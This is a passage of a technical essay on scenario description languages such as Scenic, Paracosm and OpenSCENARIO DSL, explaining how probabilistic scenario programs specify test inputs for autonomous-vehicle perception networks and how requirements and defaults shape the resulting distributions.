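# Scenario description languages as specifications of the inputs to perception systems

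## What a scenario program specifies

A scenario description language is a programming language for describing physical scenes, such as a stretch of road with cars on it, so that a computer can generate random examples of them. A scenario program specifies which objects a scene contains, where they may be, how likely each arrangement is, and global values such as the time of day and the weather. Each sample from the program is one concrete scene, which a simulator turns into a camera image or other sensor data. Engineers use this data to test, debug and retrain perception components, which are the parts of a system (usually neural networks) that turn sensor data into estimates such as boxes around cars or the distance to an obstacle. A leading example of a scenario description language is Scenic, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, first described in 2018. Most published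 work concerns self-driving cars, but there are also applications to aircraft and robots.

Such languages address a difficulty in formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a mathematical requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property Φ, and determines whether the system satisfies Φ in that environment. If it does not, the verifier usually provides a counterexample, a run that violates Φ. The paper leaves open what Φ should be for a module that distinguishes people from other objects in a camera image.

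Some neural networks do not have this problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists networks that sort numbers or compute their maximum. Their input can be any list of real numbers of the right length, and a formula gives the correct output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the general form of such a specification as a condition on the input and a condition that the output must meet whenever the input condition holds. "Detect every car" has no such pair of conditions, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels are valid road images, and nobody has a formula that finds the cars in one.

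Demanding correct behaviour on every array does not help either. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) calculate that there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise, for which no correct answer exists. In practice, machine learning engineers use a finite set of labelled photographs in place of the specification, and that set defines the right answer only for the photographs in it.

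### Describing the world and not the pixels

The first version of *Toward Verified AI*, published in July 2016 for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle and giving the neural network no specification of its own. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state formally and does not refer to any learned component. For the inputs, Seshia and his co-authors wanted a model of the environment that could generate test data. The generator would have to meet a hard constraint that defines the legal examples, a soft constraint that keeps them similar to real ones, and a condition on how random they are. The researchers expected the modelling to be difficult, because in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that allows too much will produce many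 spurious bug reports. The updated version appeared in the magazine CACM in July 2022.

Two tools from Berkeley, Scenic and VerifAI, carry out the plan. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, presented the Scenic language at a programming-languages conference, a year after a technical report on it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, extended it from still scenes to moving agents. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, built the companion toolkit, VerifAI, around Scenic as its language for environments. VerifAI takes a system, a scenario program and a property, runs simulations, and searches for scenes in which the system violates the property. Seshia is an author of all these papers, so in its first years the approach came from essentially one group. Others now build on it. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses Scenic with the simulators CARLA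 and MetaDrive. *VAST* (2026), a test toolchain for automated driving, uses Scenic instead of the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO. The 1.x versions of OpenSCENARIO describe single deterministic scenarios and version 2.0 adds constraints, whereas Scenic is based on probability distributions.

The tools all work in the semantic feature space, which is the set of all combinations of semantic parameters that a test may use. A semantic parameter is a quantity with a physical meaning, such as a car's position or the hour of day, as opposed to the brightness of a pixel. Dreossi and colleagues search this space because its coordinates suit questions about the whole system, such as the conditions under which the car might crash, and because it is compact. Describing twelve cars by two coordinates and a heading each takes 36 numbers, while the image of them takes 1.8 million.

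Most points in the semantic feature space are unrealistic too, though less severely than most pixel arrays. Fremont and colleagues point out that twelve cars placed uniformly at random would face sideways or backwards, and some would overlap. But an engineer can write down what is wrong with such scenes. "Cars face along the road" and "no two cars overlap" are short conditions on positions and headings, whereas no one knows how to state either as a condition on pixels.

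### Scenes, renderer and network

Write S for the semantic feature space, X for the set of pixel arrays and Y for the set of possible answers. Four things then make up a test:

- a distribution D over scenes s in S, which the scenario program defines;
- a renderer R, the part of the simulator that maps a scene s to an image R(s) in X;
- the network f, which maps the image to an estimate f(R(s)) in Y;
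- a labelling rule ℓ, which reads the correct answer ℓ(s) directly from the scene.

To run one test, the engineer draws a scene s from D, renders it, runs the network and compares f(R(s)) with ℓ(s). The network's error rate under the program is the probability that the two differ for a scene drawn from D. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) uses the same renderer, a function R from S to X, to search for failures over scenes rather than pixels.

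Suppose the program places one car between 20 and 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side. One draw might put it 31 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. The simulator renders that view, and the detector outputs a box or misses the car. Nobody has to label the picture by hand, because the draw already gives the car's position.

This arrangement specifies as inputs whatever pixel arrays R produces from scenes drawn from D, so nobody has to say which arrays are valid, which was the original difficulty. However, R is not part of the program. Fremont and colleagues concentrate on geometry and leave the details of rendering to the simulator. In their experiments with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a program could set the overall colour of a car, but the shapes of the car models came with the game. Shadows, reflections and road texture also depend on the simulator.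 The same program therefore specifies different inputs when it is joined to a different simulator, and someone who reads only the program can learn what scenes it describes but not what the images will look like. The appearance gap, which is the difference between these images and photographs of the same scenes, has to be measured.

Whoever writes the labelling rule ℓ has to decide whether a detector makes a mistake when it misses an object that is in the scene but hidden in the image. For example, a small car directly behind a bus doesn't appear in the image, so scenes with and without the car can produce the same image. Scenic requires by default that every object be visible from the viewpoint, but the 2019 language still allows the hidden car because its visibility test checks only distance and angle of view, not whether another object blocks the view.

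When agents move, D covers their behaviour as well as their starting positions. The test also often runs in a closed loop, in which the network's estimate steers the vehicle and the steering changes what the camera records next. The inputs to f then depend on f as well as on D and R.

### Three meanings of "specification"

Researchers call a scenario program a specification in at least three senses. All three can apply to the same code, but they support different conclusions.

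**A set of allowed scenes.** Here the program specifies which scenes are allowed, but not how likely each one is. This set is the support of D, roughly the scenes that the program can generate. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) uses Scenic in this sense to find real recordings that match a simulated failure. In its example, a car follows its lane and swerves around a stationary car once the gap falls below a threshold, which the program draws uniformly between 1 and 15 metres. A recording with a gap of 8 metres matches whether the car is still in its lane or already changing lanes, because the threshold could be below or above 8 metres.

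Falsification, the search for scenes in which the system violates its property, needs only the set of scenes the program can generate, because any violating scene is a counterexample, however rarely the program would draw it. This set can be far larger than the program's author had in mind. For example, Scenic can add Gaussian noise to a taxi's position, with a default standard deviation of one metre. The noise is unbounded, so the set includes scenes with the taxi anywhere the other requirements permit, even though nearly every scene drawn keeps it within a few metres of its starting point. A soft requirement, which must hold only with a stated minimum probability below one, does not restrict the set, because scenes that break it remain possible.

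A scenario program can specify **a distribution over scenes**. Training sets, accuracy figures and statistical guarantees all need its probabilities. Fremont and colleagues use this sense when they describe the program as specifying the distribution of environments in which the system should work with high probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator requiring, with confidence z, that a braking system never bring the car closer than x metres to the one in front in at least y per cent of cases. That percentage is undefined without a distribution of cases. A hypothetical detector that misses 2 per cent of cars by day and 30 per cent at night would miss 4.8 per cent overall under a program with one night scene in ten, and 16 per cent under a program with half its scenes at night, although both programs allow the same scenes. For the same reason,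 falsification can find counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee, as Vin and colleagues note.

Under this reading, there are still two different ways to choose D. Fremont and colleagues mention a distance between cars that follows a distribution learned from data, so that the scenes resemble those on real roads. They also write programs to produce rare and difficult scenes, because a network learns little about accidents from ordinary traffic. An error rate under the second kind of program measures performance on hard cases, so it should not be quoted as an error rate on the road.

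A scenario program can specify an assumption about the environment, meaning the conditions under which the engineer promises that the system works. Engineers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain, and Fremont and colleagues suggest writing it as a very general scenario program. Compositional proofs, which derive a claim about a whole system from claims about its parts, depend on assumptions of this kind. Vin and colleagues write them as contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Their braking system measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and takes the median of the three readings. The makers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the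 median is accurate whatever the camera's neural network outputs. The distance measurement therefore needs no simulation under those conditions, and testing can concentrate on the remaining ones.

An assumption may be false on the actual road, and then the guarantee does not apply there. Seshia and colleagues therefore ask that the system be able to monitor its assumptions efficiently while it runs. They would also like each assumption to be as weak as possible, so that it excludes few environment behaviours. Ideally, an assumption would allow exactly what Dreossi and colleagues call the validity domain, the set of all environment behaviours for which the system satisfies its property. An assumption is sufficient if it allows only behaviours in that set.

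This reading is difficult to apply when monitoring perception. Kim and colleagues can test whether a recording fits a program because the recording includes labels for each object's position and behaviour. A car in traffic has only the labels that its own perception component supplies. If the assumption concerns the width of the car ahead, the system may have to use that component to check the conditions under which the component is reliable. A separate sensor can detect rain without this circularity, but many semantic parameters, such as the exact position and heading of every vehicle in view, have no such independent sensor.

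### How pixel perturbations differ

Most work on verifying image networks instead allows every input array in which each pixel value is within a small number ε of its value in a reference image x₀. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* uses this condition, which needs no renderer or model of the world.

Dreossi and colleagues give an example of each. In the pixel version, the fast gradient sign method starts with an image, such as a photograph of a stop sign. It computes how the network's loss, a measure of its error, would change with each pixel value, then shifts each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A person may see no difference, but the network may now report a different sign.

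For the semantic version, they used an emergency braking system whose camera fed Inception-v3, an image classifier. They rendered road scenes and varied another car's distance ahead, its sideways position, and the brightness of the image. The network misclassified some of the images. In one failure, the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the mistake could violate the safe-distance property. Ranking the two failures requires a system property and a known distance, neither of which is in the pixel array alone.

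The two cases also differ in where the correct label comes from. In the stop-sign example, it carries over from x₀, on the grounds that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. The specification therefore covers only pictures close to a labelled one. Dreossi and colleagues call this local robustness, and distinguish it from global robustness to changes across a whole population of inputs. When a car moves sideways, many pixels change by large amounts, and the correct box moves with the car. No small ε would cover that change, but the scene still determines the correct box.

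Pixel specifications still have two advantages. First, the set of allowed inputs is a simple mathematical object, so for some networks a verifier can prove that no input in the set changes the answer. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so it can sample scenes but cannot reason about R in that way. Second, pixel specifications are useful for security, because a stop sign with a calculated disturbance in its pixels is almost certainly not the rendering of any scene, and sampling from a scenario program will not find it. Dreossi and colleagues accept that arbitrary modifications are worth studying when the concern is an attacker, but they argue that for a system that has to cope with ordinary roads, changes that could happen on a road should come first.

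### The order of work

An engineer starts by writing the program, which amounts to choosing D. She then has to check that the program defines the distribution she meant, because a requirement that discards some scenes makes the others more likely. Next she can draw scenes, measure where an image detector fails, and retrain it on the kinds of scene it handles badly. She can then search for failures in a closed loop, with the detector inside a vehicle that brakes and steers on its estimates. After the runs, she has to work out what a finite number of them proves, and for which distribution. Any such proof concerns rendered images, so she also needs to measure how much R differs from a real camera. She needs all of this before she can judge whether a readable program is easier to audit than its main alternative, the learned generator, a neural network that produces images after training on data.

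## Writing the scenario program

Fremont and colleagues introduce Scenic with a small example, the view from one car of another that somebody has parked badly. In the syntax of Scenic 3, the current major version, the program has five statements:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model

ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
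    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

The first statement loads the world model for Grand Theft Auto V. A world model is a Scenic library that describes one simulator. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so the world model has to supply the class `Car` and the positions of the roads and kerbs.

The second statement creates the car that carries the camera. The simulator renders the image from the viewpoint of the object named `ego`. The program gives no position for this car, so Scenic uses the defaults from the class `Car`, which place it at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic.

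The program next defines `spot`, a point on the kerb. In Scenic, a region is a set of points in space, and `visible curb` is the part of the kerb region visible from the ego car. Scenic picks `spot` uniformly at random from that part. Because `spot` is an `OrientedPoint`, it also has a direction, which Scenic takes from the road.

The fourth statement samples an angle. `Range(10, 20)` gives a size between 10 and 20 degrees, with every value equally likely, and `Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks the sign. The car's nose therefore always points at least 10 degrees towards the kerb or away from it.

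The last statement puts the second car on the road side of the chosen point, leaves a gap of half a metre, and turns the car by the angle relative to `roadDirection`, a vector field that gives the direction of traffic at every point. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north, and on a road running east the car would stand almost perpendicular to the lanes.

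### Defaults and dependencies

Much of what this program specifies is in the library rather than in its five statements. A Scenic class lists properties with default values, which Scenic evaluates separately for each object. In the Grand Theft Auto world model, a car's model is chosen uniformly at random from 13, its colour follows real statistics on car colours, and its width and length depend on its model. The parked car therefore has a random shape and colour, although the program mentions neither.

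Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing tilt relative to roadDirection` are called specifiers. Each one sets one or more properties of an object and may depend on other properties. To leave a half-metre gap, Scenic needs the car's width, which depends on the model. To find the direction of the road at the car, it needs the car's position. So Scenic chooses the model, looks up the width, computes the position and then sets the heading, whatever order the author wrote the specifiers in.

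In an ordinary object-oriented language, the author would have to sample a car model, look up its width, calculate the position, and pass both the model and the position to the code that creates the car. In Scenic, an author who wants a bus adds `with model BUS`, and the language adjusts the position automatically.

Scenic first pairs every property with exactly one specifier. Some specifiers set a property only optionally. For example, `left of spot` optionally sets the heading to that of `spot`, but `facing` overrides it. An explicit setting takes precedence over an optional one, and an optional one over the class default. Scenic then builds a graph of which properties each specifier depends on, and evaluates each specifier after the properties it depends on. The program is invalid if two specifiers explicitly set the same property or if the graph contains a cycle. Describing a car as `left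 of (10, 20), facing toward ego` creates a cycle. A pair of coordinates has no direction, so Scenic must know the car's heading to determine which way is left, but it must know the car's position to determine the heading that faces the ego car.

The order in which Scenic evaluates an object's properties can affect the scenes it generates. In the badly parked car program, Scenic fixes the car's centre before it turns the car. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the centre is 1.4 metres from the kerb, and a corner crosses the kerb if the car is turned more than about 13.5 degrees. Fremont and colleagues require cars in their driving study to lie wholly on the road. If the road region ends at the kerb, Scenic discards the sharper angles for a car of this size, so the scenes contain only angles from 10 to about 13.5 degrees, although the code specifies 10 to 20.

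Reusing a variable within a scene reuses its random value, so `x = Range(0, 1)` followed by `(x, x)` gives points only on the diagonal of a square. If an author adds a second parked car and reuses `tilt`, the two cars will match in angle in every scene. To make the angles independent, the author has to draw a separate value for each car.

Scenic also prohibits `if` statements that depend on random values, except in the code for moving agents, so an author cannot directly write "if it is raining, leave out the second car." Fremont and colleagues accepted this restriction because it lets Scenic rule out impossible placements before it starts sampling.

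### Conditions on the whole scene

The `param` statement sets global parameters for properties that belong to no object, such as the time of day and the weather. Scenic passes these parameters to the simulator without interpreting them. The Grand Theft Auto model has 14 types of weather, and an author can fix one, make all of them equally likely, or make clear weather three times as likely as snow.

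Other conditions concern relations between objects. Scenic checks some of them by default, including that objects do not overlap and that they lie within the workspace. Programmers can add their own with `require`. Adding `require (distance to parked) > 10` to the example would exclude every scene in which the parked car is within 10 metres of the camera. Programmers can also narrow someone else's program by importing it unchanged and adding a `require` statement below the import.

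A soft requirement includes a probability. For example, `require[0.9]` followed by a condition makes Scenic enforce the condition with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignore it. Fremont and colleagues suggest this for training sets in which at least 90 per cent of the images should show a car driving on the right-hand side of the road. Hard and soft requirements both change the relative frequency of the scenes that remain.

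Mutation widens a scenario by adding Gaussian noise to an object's position and heading. The statement `mutate parked` applies this noise to the parked car, with a default standard deviation of 5 degrees for the heading, and `mutate parked by 2` doubles the noise in both position and heading. Scenic adds the noise after running the rest of the program but before checking the requirements. The noise therefore cannot leave the parked car overlapping another one, but it does change the half-metre gap, because the program doesn't require that gap after Scenic has placed the car.

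### How general to make the program

A scenario program can describe anything from one exact scene to "a car on the road". A program for one exact scene gives the coordinates and heading of each object, perhaps copied from an image on which a detector failed. It can be used to reproduce the failure and check whether retraining fixed it, but it provides no information about any other scene.

A `mutate` statement adds noise to the exact scene to generate similar ones. If the detector fails on most of them, the failure does not depend on the precise placement. But this test does not identify the cause, because the noise moves everything at once. To find the cause, Fremont and colleagues also keep some features of a failing scene fixed while they vary others. They then write a broader program around the cause. Retraining on scenes from that program makes the network less likely to learn only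 the one image it got wrong.

The badly parked car program is in the middle of the scale. Its scenes vary far more than noisy copies of one scene and have far more structure than randomly placed objects. Programs of this kind suit rare or difficult conditions, but somebody has to think of the condition before writing the program.

The most general programs are meant to cover everything the system should be able to handle, and engineers use them to search for failures nobody predicted. But a program that sounds general may leave out scenes that a more specific one would generate. For example, a program that just creates two cars will never generate a badly parked one, because by default a car faces exactly along the road. A detector that fails on every badly parked car could therefore pass that test perfectly. It makes sense to use specific programs alongside a general one, and to read the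 library's defaults before treating the general one as complete.

### Moving agents

To make an object move, the author gives it a behaviour, a function that runs alongside the simulation and chooses actions, such as a throttle setting or steering angle, at each time step. Fremont and colleagues' next example is a badly parked car that pulls into the road as the ego car approaches. In one of their behaviours that suits this example, the car does nothing until the ego car is within 15 metres, then starts to follow its lane.

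Behaviours can be random too. In another example, a car brakes when a pedestrian is too close. Scenic draws the critical distance, between 4 and 7 metres, once when the behaviour starts. It draws a new braking strength at every time step in which the car brakes. As a result, some drivers are more cautious than others, and each driver brakes slightly unevenly.

Interrupts add exceptions to a behaviour without changing its code. For example, an author can give the library's lane-following behaviour an interrupt that fires when any object is within 5 metres. The car then brakes fully for one time step and resumes lane following where it left off, unless the object is still too close. If there are several interrupts, later ones take precedence, so collision avoidance, if listed last, can interrupt an overtaking manoeuvre.

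Temporal requirements restrict how a scene develops. `require always` specifies that a condition must hold at every time step, and `require eventually` that it must hold at some step. If a run violates the requirement, Scenic discards the whole simulation and starts again. This wastes more computation than discarding a static scene, because the simulator has already done some of the work.

Authors can also package scenarios as modules and combine them. A module for a parked car might take the gap to the kerb as an argument, and a larger program could use it twice with different gaps. Scenic can also choose between modules at random, but only among those that the current place allows. Suppose an author gives a weight of 2 to a driver who runs a red light, and a weight of 1 each to a jaywalker and a parked car. The red-light driver should appear half the time. On a road with no shoulder to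 park on, the parked car is excluded, and the red-light driver should appear two thirds of the time.

Formally, a complete program with moving agents produces a starting scene and a policy, a rule that maps everything that has happened so far to the agents' next actions. The simulator's physics turns those actions into motion, so the program alone does not fix the agents' paths. For example, two simulators with different braking models can run the same program and produce different movements.

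### What Scenic 3 changed

Scenic 2 treated the world as flat and every object as a box. That is usually good enough for traffic, but it fails indoors, where a robot vacuum cleaner under a table counts as a collision because their outlines overlap when seen from above. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, rebuilt the language in three dimensions. Objects can now have any shape that a 3D mesh can represent, and Scenic checks collisions and containment against that shape.

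Adding a third dimension made some phrases ambiguous. A plane "facing" a runway might only be turned towards it, or might also point its nose down at it, so Scenic 3 has a separate specifier for each. Placing a chair "below" a floating cube and also "on" the floor would have been an error in Scenic 2, because both phrases set the position. In Scenic 3, `on` can modify a position that another specifier has already set, so it drops the chair straight down onto the floor. Numbered priorities decide which specifier sets the chair's orientation. Here `on` takes precedence over `below`, so the chair stands upright even if the cube is tilted.

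Vin and colleagues used the new geometry to test the default controller of a robot vacuum cleaner in rooms with a dining table, chairs, a couch and a varying number of toys. Scenic 2 could not have represented these rooms. The robot had to clean more than a third of the floor within five minutes. The researchers ran 25 simulations for each number of toys. With 16 toys, the robot failed in 11 of the 25 runs (44 per cent), though the exact failure rate is uncertain with so few runs.

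For perception, the more important change is to visibility. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewpoint to each object and takes account of anything in between, so it can recognise that a small car behind a bus is hidden. Vin and colleagues show why this matters for labels. Their example is a car that approaches an intersection behind a row of buildings. They want only the hard cases, in which the car stays hidden until it is close:

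```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

Scenic 2 would have labelled the car as visible while it was still behind the buildings, and in earlier projects people had to remove such images by hand. The visibility check only accounts for objects that Scenic knows about, so a tree that exists in the simulator but not in the scenario program does not count as blocking the view. The author also sets how many rays Scenic uses, and if there are too few, they could all miss a small visible part of an object.

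The word `until` in this requirement is also new. Scenic 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about the order of events. A single statement can now require that two cars enter an intersection only after a third car does, which took eight lines of code in Scenic 2.

Updating an old program can change its distribution. Scenic's version history lists a change of syntax that requires the word `new` before each object. Authors will notice this at once because old programs stop working. But the history also lists changes of meaning. Objects no longer have to be visible from the ego car by default, so a program that relied on the old rule can now generate images without the object of interest. Authors who want the old rule have to request it. As of September 2025, the newest version listed was 3.0.0.

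### Other languages

Scenic's closest relatives also describe road scenes in code, but they treat probability differently. In *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), a language from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, the scenario's author names parameters and their possible values. The 2.x versions of the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, are now called OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language). They succeed M-SDL, the Measurable Scenario Description Language of the company Foretellix. The publisher, ASAM (the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems), released version 2.0.0 in July 2022 (ASAM, 2022), and the current version is 2.2.0, of 19 March 2026 (ASAM, 2026). Foretellix, BMW, Bosch, Siemens and Volvo are among the DSL's authors. The 1.x versions continue as a separate standard, OpenSCENARIO XML.

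| | Scenic 3 | Paracosm | OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Built in | None in the program; a test generator picks the values | None built in; external functions can supply them |
| Constraints | Hard, soft and temporal requirements | Ranges and lists of values; no overlapping objects | Constraints on parameters, timing and the order of events |
| Geometry | 3D shapes, relative positions, visibility | Roads built from segments and junctions; 3D shapes | Lanes, distances and positions relative to other vehicles |
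| Tool support | Interfaces to CARLA, Webots and other simulators | Its own game engine; export of road networks | Strong industry backing; limited open-source support |

In Paracosm, an author might write that the light lies between 0.2 and 1.0 and that the road has 2, 4 or 6 lanes. These are ranges without probabilities. The test generator then tries to cover them well, and Majumdar and colleagues define what that means. For parameters with a limited number of values, they choose a number k and ask that the tests include every combination of values of every k parameters. For continuous parameters, they measure dispersion, the volume of the largest box in the parameter space that contains no test. If A is the set of tests, then

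dispersion(A) = sup { vol(B) : B is a box that contains no point of A }.

Smaller values mean better coverage.

Majumdar and colleagues show that, with N two-valued parameters, about 2^k (k log N − log δ) random tests are enough to cover every combination of values of any k parameters, with a probability of failure of about δ. For ten parameters, all pairs of values (k = 2) and δ = 0.01, that comes to 37 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every full combination. Random choice works less well for continuous parameters, because a limited number of random points tends to leave large gaps. Paracosm therefore uses a deterministic sequence to space the points out.

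This approach suits an engineer who does not know how often each condition occurs and does not want to guess. However, the resulting failure rate measures the share of the parameter range in which the system fails, not how often it would fail in actual driving.

A Paracosm program also describes the images more fully than a Scenic program does. Each Paracosm object has a textured 3D shape for the renderer and a physical model for the simulator, whereas Scenic leaves most of the appearance to whichever simulator runs the program. However, programmers who use Paracosm are more closely tied to one renderer.

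OpenSCENARIO DSL is the furthest from defining a distribution. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, from version 2.0, defines a scenario as a set of traces, where a trace records the state of all the traffic over a period of time. The standard deliberately does not specify how a tool should choose traces from this set. One tool may produce a single trace, another a representative variety, and a third whichever traces reach a coverage target soonest. All of them comply, so the same file can produce different failure rates in different tools.

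The set can be surprisingly large. One of ASAM's examples describes a vehicle that starts from rest, reaches 10 km/h, and then continues at between 10 and 15 km/h. The first phase sets only the speeds at its beginning and end, so it allows the gentle start most people would imagine, but also a vehicle that races ahead, stops and reverses before settling at 10 km/h. The author has to rule out unwanted behavior explicitly.

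ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) confirms that version 2.2.0 still has no built-in distribution function for parameter values and refers authors who need one to external functions. ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to connect a normal distribution written in C++ to a vehicle's speed. This works, but it puts the probabilities in a separate file, in a different programming language, so someone reading the scenario can't see them.

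The standard should let many tools read the same file. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, found that open-source tools did not yet fully support it. ScenarioRunner, the usual program for running scenarios in the CARLA simulator, supported only part of the language, and existing parsers stopped with syntax errors on the standard's own libraries. Gamage and Gamage wrote a new compiler and demonstrated it on a scenario in which a lorry cuts in front of a car and brakes hard. They also criticise Scenic and Paracosm, arguing that languages developed separately, without standard semantics, make it hard to move scenarios between tools. Scenic partly addresses this with a general driving library, which let Fremont and colleagues run the same program in CARLA and another simulator, LGSVL.

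Scenic's advantage for testing a perception component is clearest when the result is a percentage, because the program includes the probabilities. The standard may be the better choice for a company that has to exchange descriptions of manoeuvres with suppliers, and the company can attach its own probability distributions.

### Programs drafted by language models

Writing these programs takes skill, and there are far more descriptions of dangerous situations than people to encode them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Crash Injury Research Engineering Network alone has more than 2,500 detailed crash reports with written accounts and diagrams. Several groups have therefore used large language models to write the programs.

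ScenicNL, a system from 2024, turns police crash reports into Scenic programs. It chains several prompts and sends the compiler's feedback to the language model so that the model can correct its syntax. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) criticises earlier systems for ignoring the diagrams in crash reports, which often show the vehicles' positions more precisely than the text does. Its pipeline gives both to GPT-4o mini, which writes a description in an extended version of Scenic. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses an iterative method that retrieves relevant material and adds it to the prompt.

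A draft may fail to compile, or it may compile but describe the wrong events. Results from the *ScenicRules* benchmark suggest that the second problem is harder. *ScenicRules* gave a language model an overview of Scenic, its main syntax, a few descriptions paired with finished programs, and then a one-paragraph description of a collision. Most of the programs followed Scenic's structure and syntax closely, and the remaining errors mainly involved complicated spatial relations and complex behaviour. The paper reports these results only qualitatively, so they don't show how often a draft matches its description.

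We can't expect compiler feedback to catch such errors. If a model leaves out `relative to roadDirection` in the badly parked car program, the program still compiles, but the car's angle is measured from north instead of from the road's direction. If it writes `right of` instead of `left of`, the program also compiles, but the car is on the wrong side of the kerb. Scenic might then reject every scene because the car is off the road, which would alert the author. A wrong angle on a wide road would produce no such warning, so someone has to sample several scenes and compare them with the report and its diagram to find it.

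Matching a program to a crash report also doesn't determine its probabilities. A report describes one crash, at one speed and in one kind of weather. The 2026 pipeline generates thousands of variations from a single report, changing the conditions, behaviour and timing while staying consistent with the original incident. That consistency limits which scenes are possible, but a single crash contains no evidence of how likely each variation is. Someone has to justify the ranges of these variations separately before using the program to estimate a failure rate, whether a language model or a person chose them. A draft with arbitrary ranges may be good enough for a search that only needs to find one genuine failure.

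## Checking which distribution the program defines

Reading a scenario program line by line can give the wrong idea of how often each kind of scene appears. The *Scene Generation* page of Scenic's documentation defines the distribution in two steps. The first step runs the program without its `require` statements, making a random choice wherever the code contains a distribution, so that every possible run has a probability. The second step discards the runs that break a requirement and scales up the probabilities of the others to add up to one.

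Write D₀ for the distribution after the first step and α for the probability that a scene drawn from D₀ meets every requirement. The program then defines

D(s) = D₀(s) / α if the scene s meets every requirement, and D(s) = 0 otherwise.

Fremont and colleagues give a one-variable example, `x = Range(0, 1)` followed by `require x > 0.5`. Half of the draws meet the requirement, so α is 0.5, the density doubles above 0.5, and x is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

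Scenic uses rejection sampling to draw from D. It draws scenes from D₀ until one meets the requirements. This gives exactly D, however complicated the requirements are. Any two scenes that pass keep their relative probabilities, but the relative probabilities of groups of scenes change when the requirements reject a larger share of one group than of another.

### How requirements shift frequencies

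Suppose a program picks a wide or a narrow street with equal probability, places several cars on it at random, and rejects the scene if the cars do not fit. The cars fit in 90 per cent of the draws with wide streets but only 30 per cent of those with narrow ones. If 1,000 draws are split evenly between the two, 450 scenes with wide streets and 150 with narrow streets are accepted. Narrow streets therefore make up 25 per cent of the accepted scenes, although the program picks them half the time.

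The author could compensate by drawing narrow streets three times as often as wide ones. Of 1,000 draws, 225 would then pass on each kind of street. But she needs the two acceptance rates to work out this ratio, and they aren't in the code. It is simpler to write a separate program for each kind of street and generate the same number of scenes from both.

The badly parked car from the previous section has the same problem. Where the road ends at the kerb, the 4.5-metre car fits at only 35 per cent of the angles between 10 and 20 degrees. A 3.5-metre car of the same width fits at angles up to about 18 degrees, or 81 per cent of the range. If the program draws the two lengths equally often, the longer car appears in only 30 per cent of the accepted scenes, even though nothing in the program links a car's length to how often it appears.

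Scenic's default requirements shift frequencies too, although they appear nowhere in the program. With the default visibility check of the older versions, this happens even in the shortest program:

```
ego = new Car
new Car
```

The program places both cars uniformly at random on the road. With the visibility check, Scenic keeps a scene only if the second car is in view of the first, which is more likely where the camera has a lot of road in front of it. If the camera sees 450 square metres of road at one junction and 150 in one lane, a second car placed at random is about three times as likely to be in view from the junction, so accepted scenes have the camera there about three times as often as in the lane.

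If the author writes `new Car on visible road` instead, Scenic picks the second car's position from whatever road is in view, so the visibility check no longer makes junction scenes more likely. "One car seen from another" describes both programs, but a detector tested with the first will be given more junction scenes.

Scenic 3 still checks for collision and containment by default, but an object's properties can switch checks off. In Scenic's source code, the collision check ignores a pair of objects if either has the property `allowCollisions`, and the visibility check ignores non-occluding objects when testing whether a view is blocked. A world model can set such properties as class defaults, so an author has to read the library to know which checks apply to her scenes.

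### Shared random values

Writing `x = Range(0, 1)` and then `(x, x)` gives points on the diagonal of a square. Someone who meant to fill the square could easily miss the mistake in the output, because each coordinate by itself is uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases. Plotting one coordinate against the other shows the difference.

Scenic's `resample` function draws a fresh value from the same distribution, but it doesn't always make two values independent. It keeps the distribution's parameters fixed, even if those are random themselves:

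```
longest = Range(2, 10)
gap = Range(0, longest)
otherGap = resample(gap)
```

Both gaps depend on one draw of `longest`, so they tend to be large or small together, with a correlation of about 0.28. The author may want this, for example if dense traffic should have short gaps throughout. If she wants independent gaps, she has to draw a separate `longest` for each gap.

### When Scenic tosses the coin for a soft requirement

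Scenic treats `require[p] B` as a biased coin toss that enforces the condition B with probability p. The guarantee that B holds in at least a fraction p of the scenes depends on how often Scenic tosses the coin.

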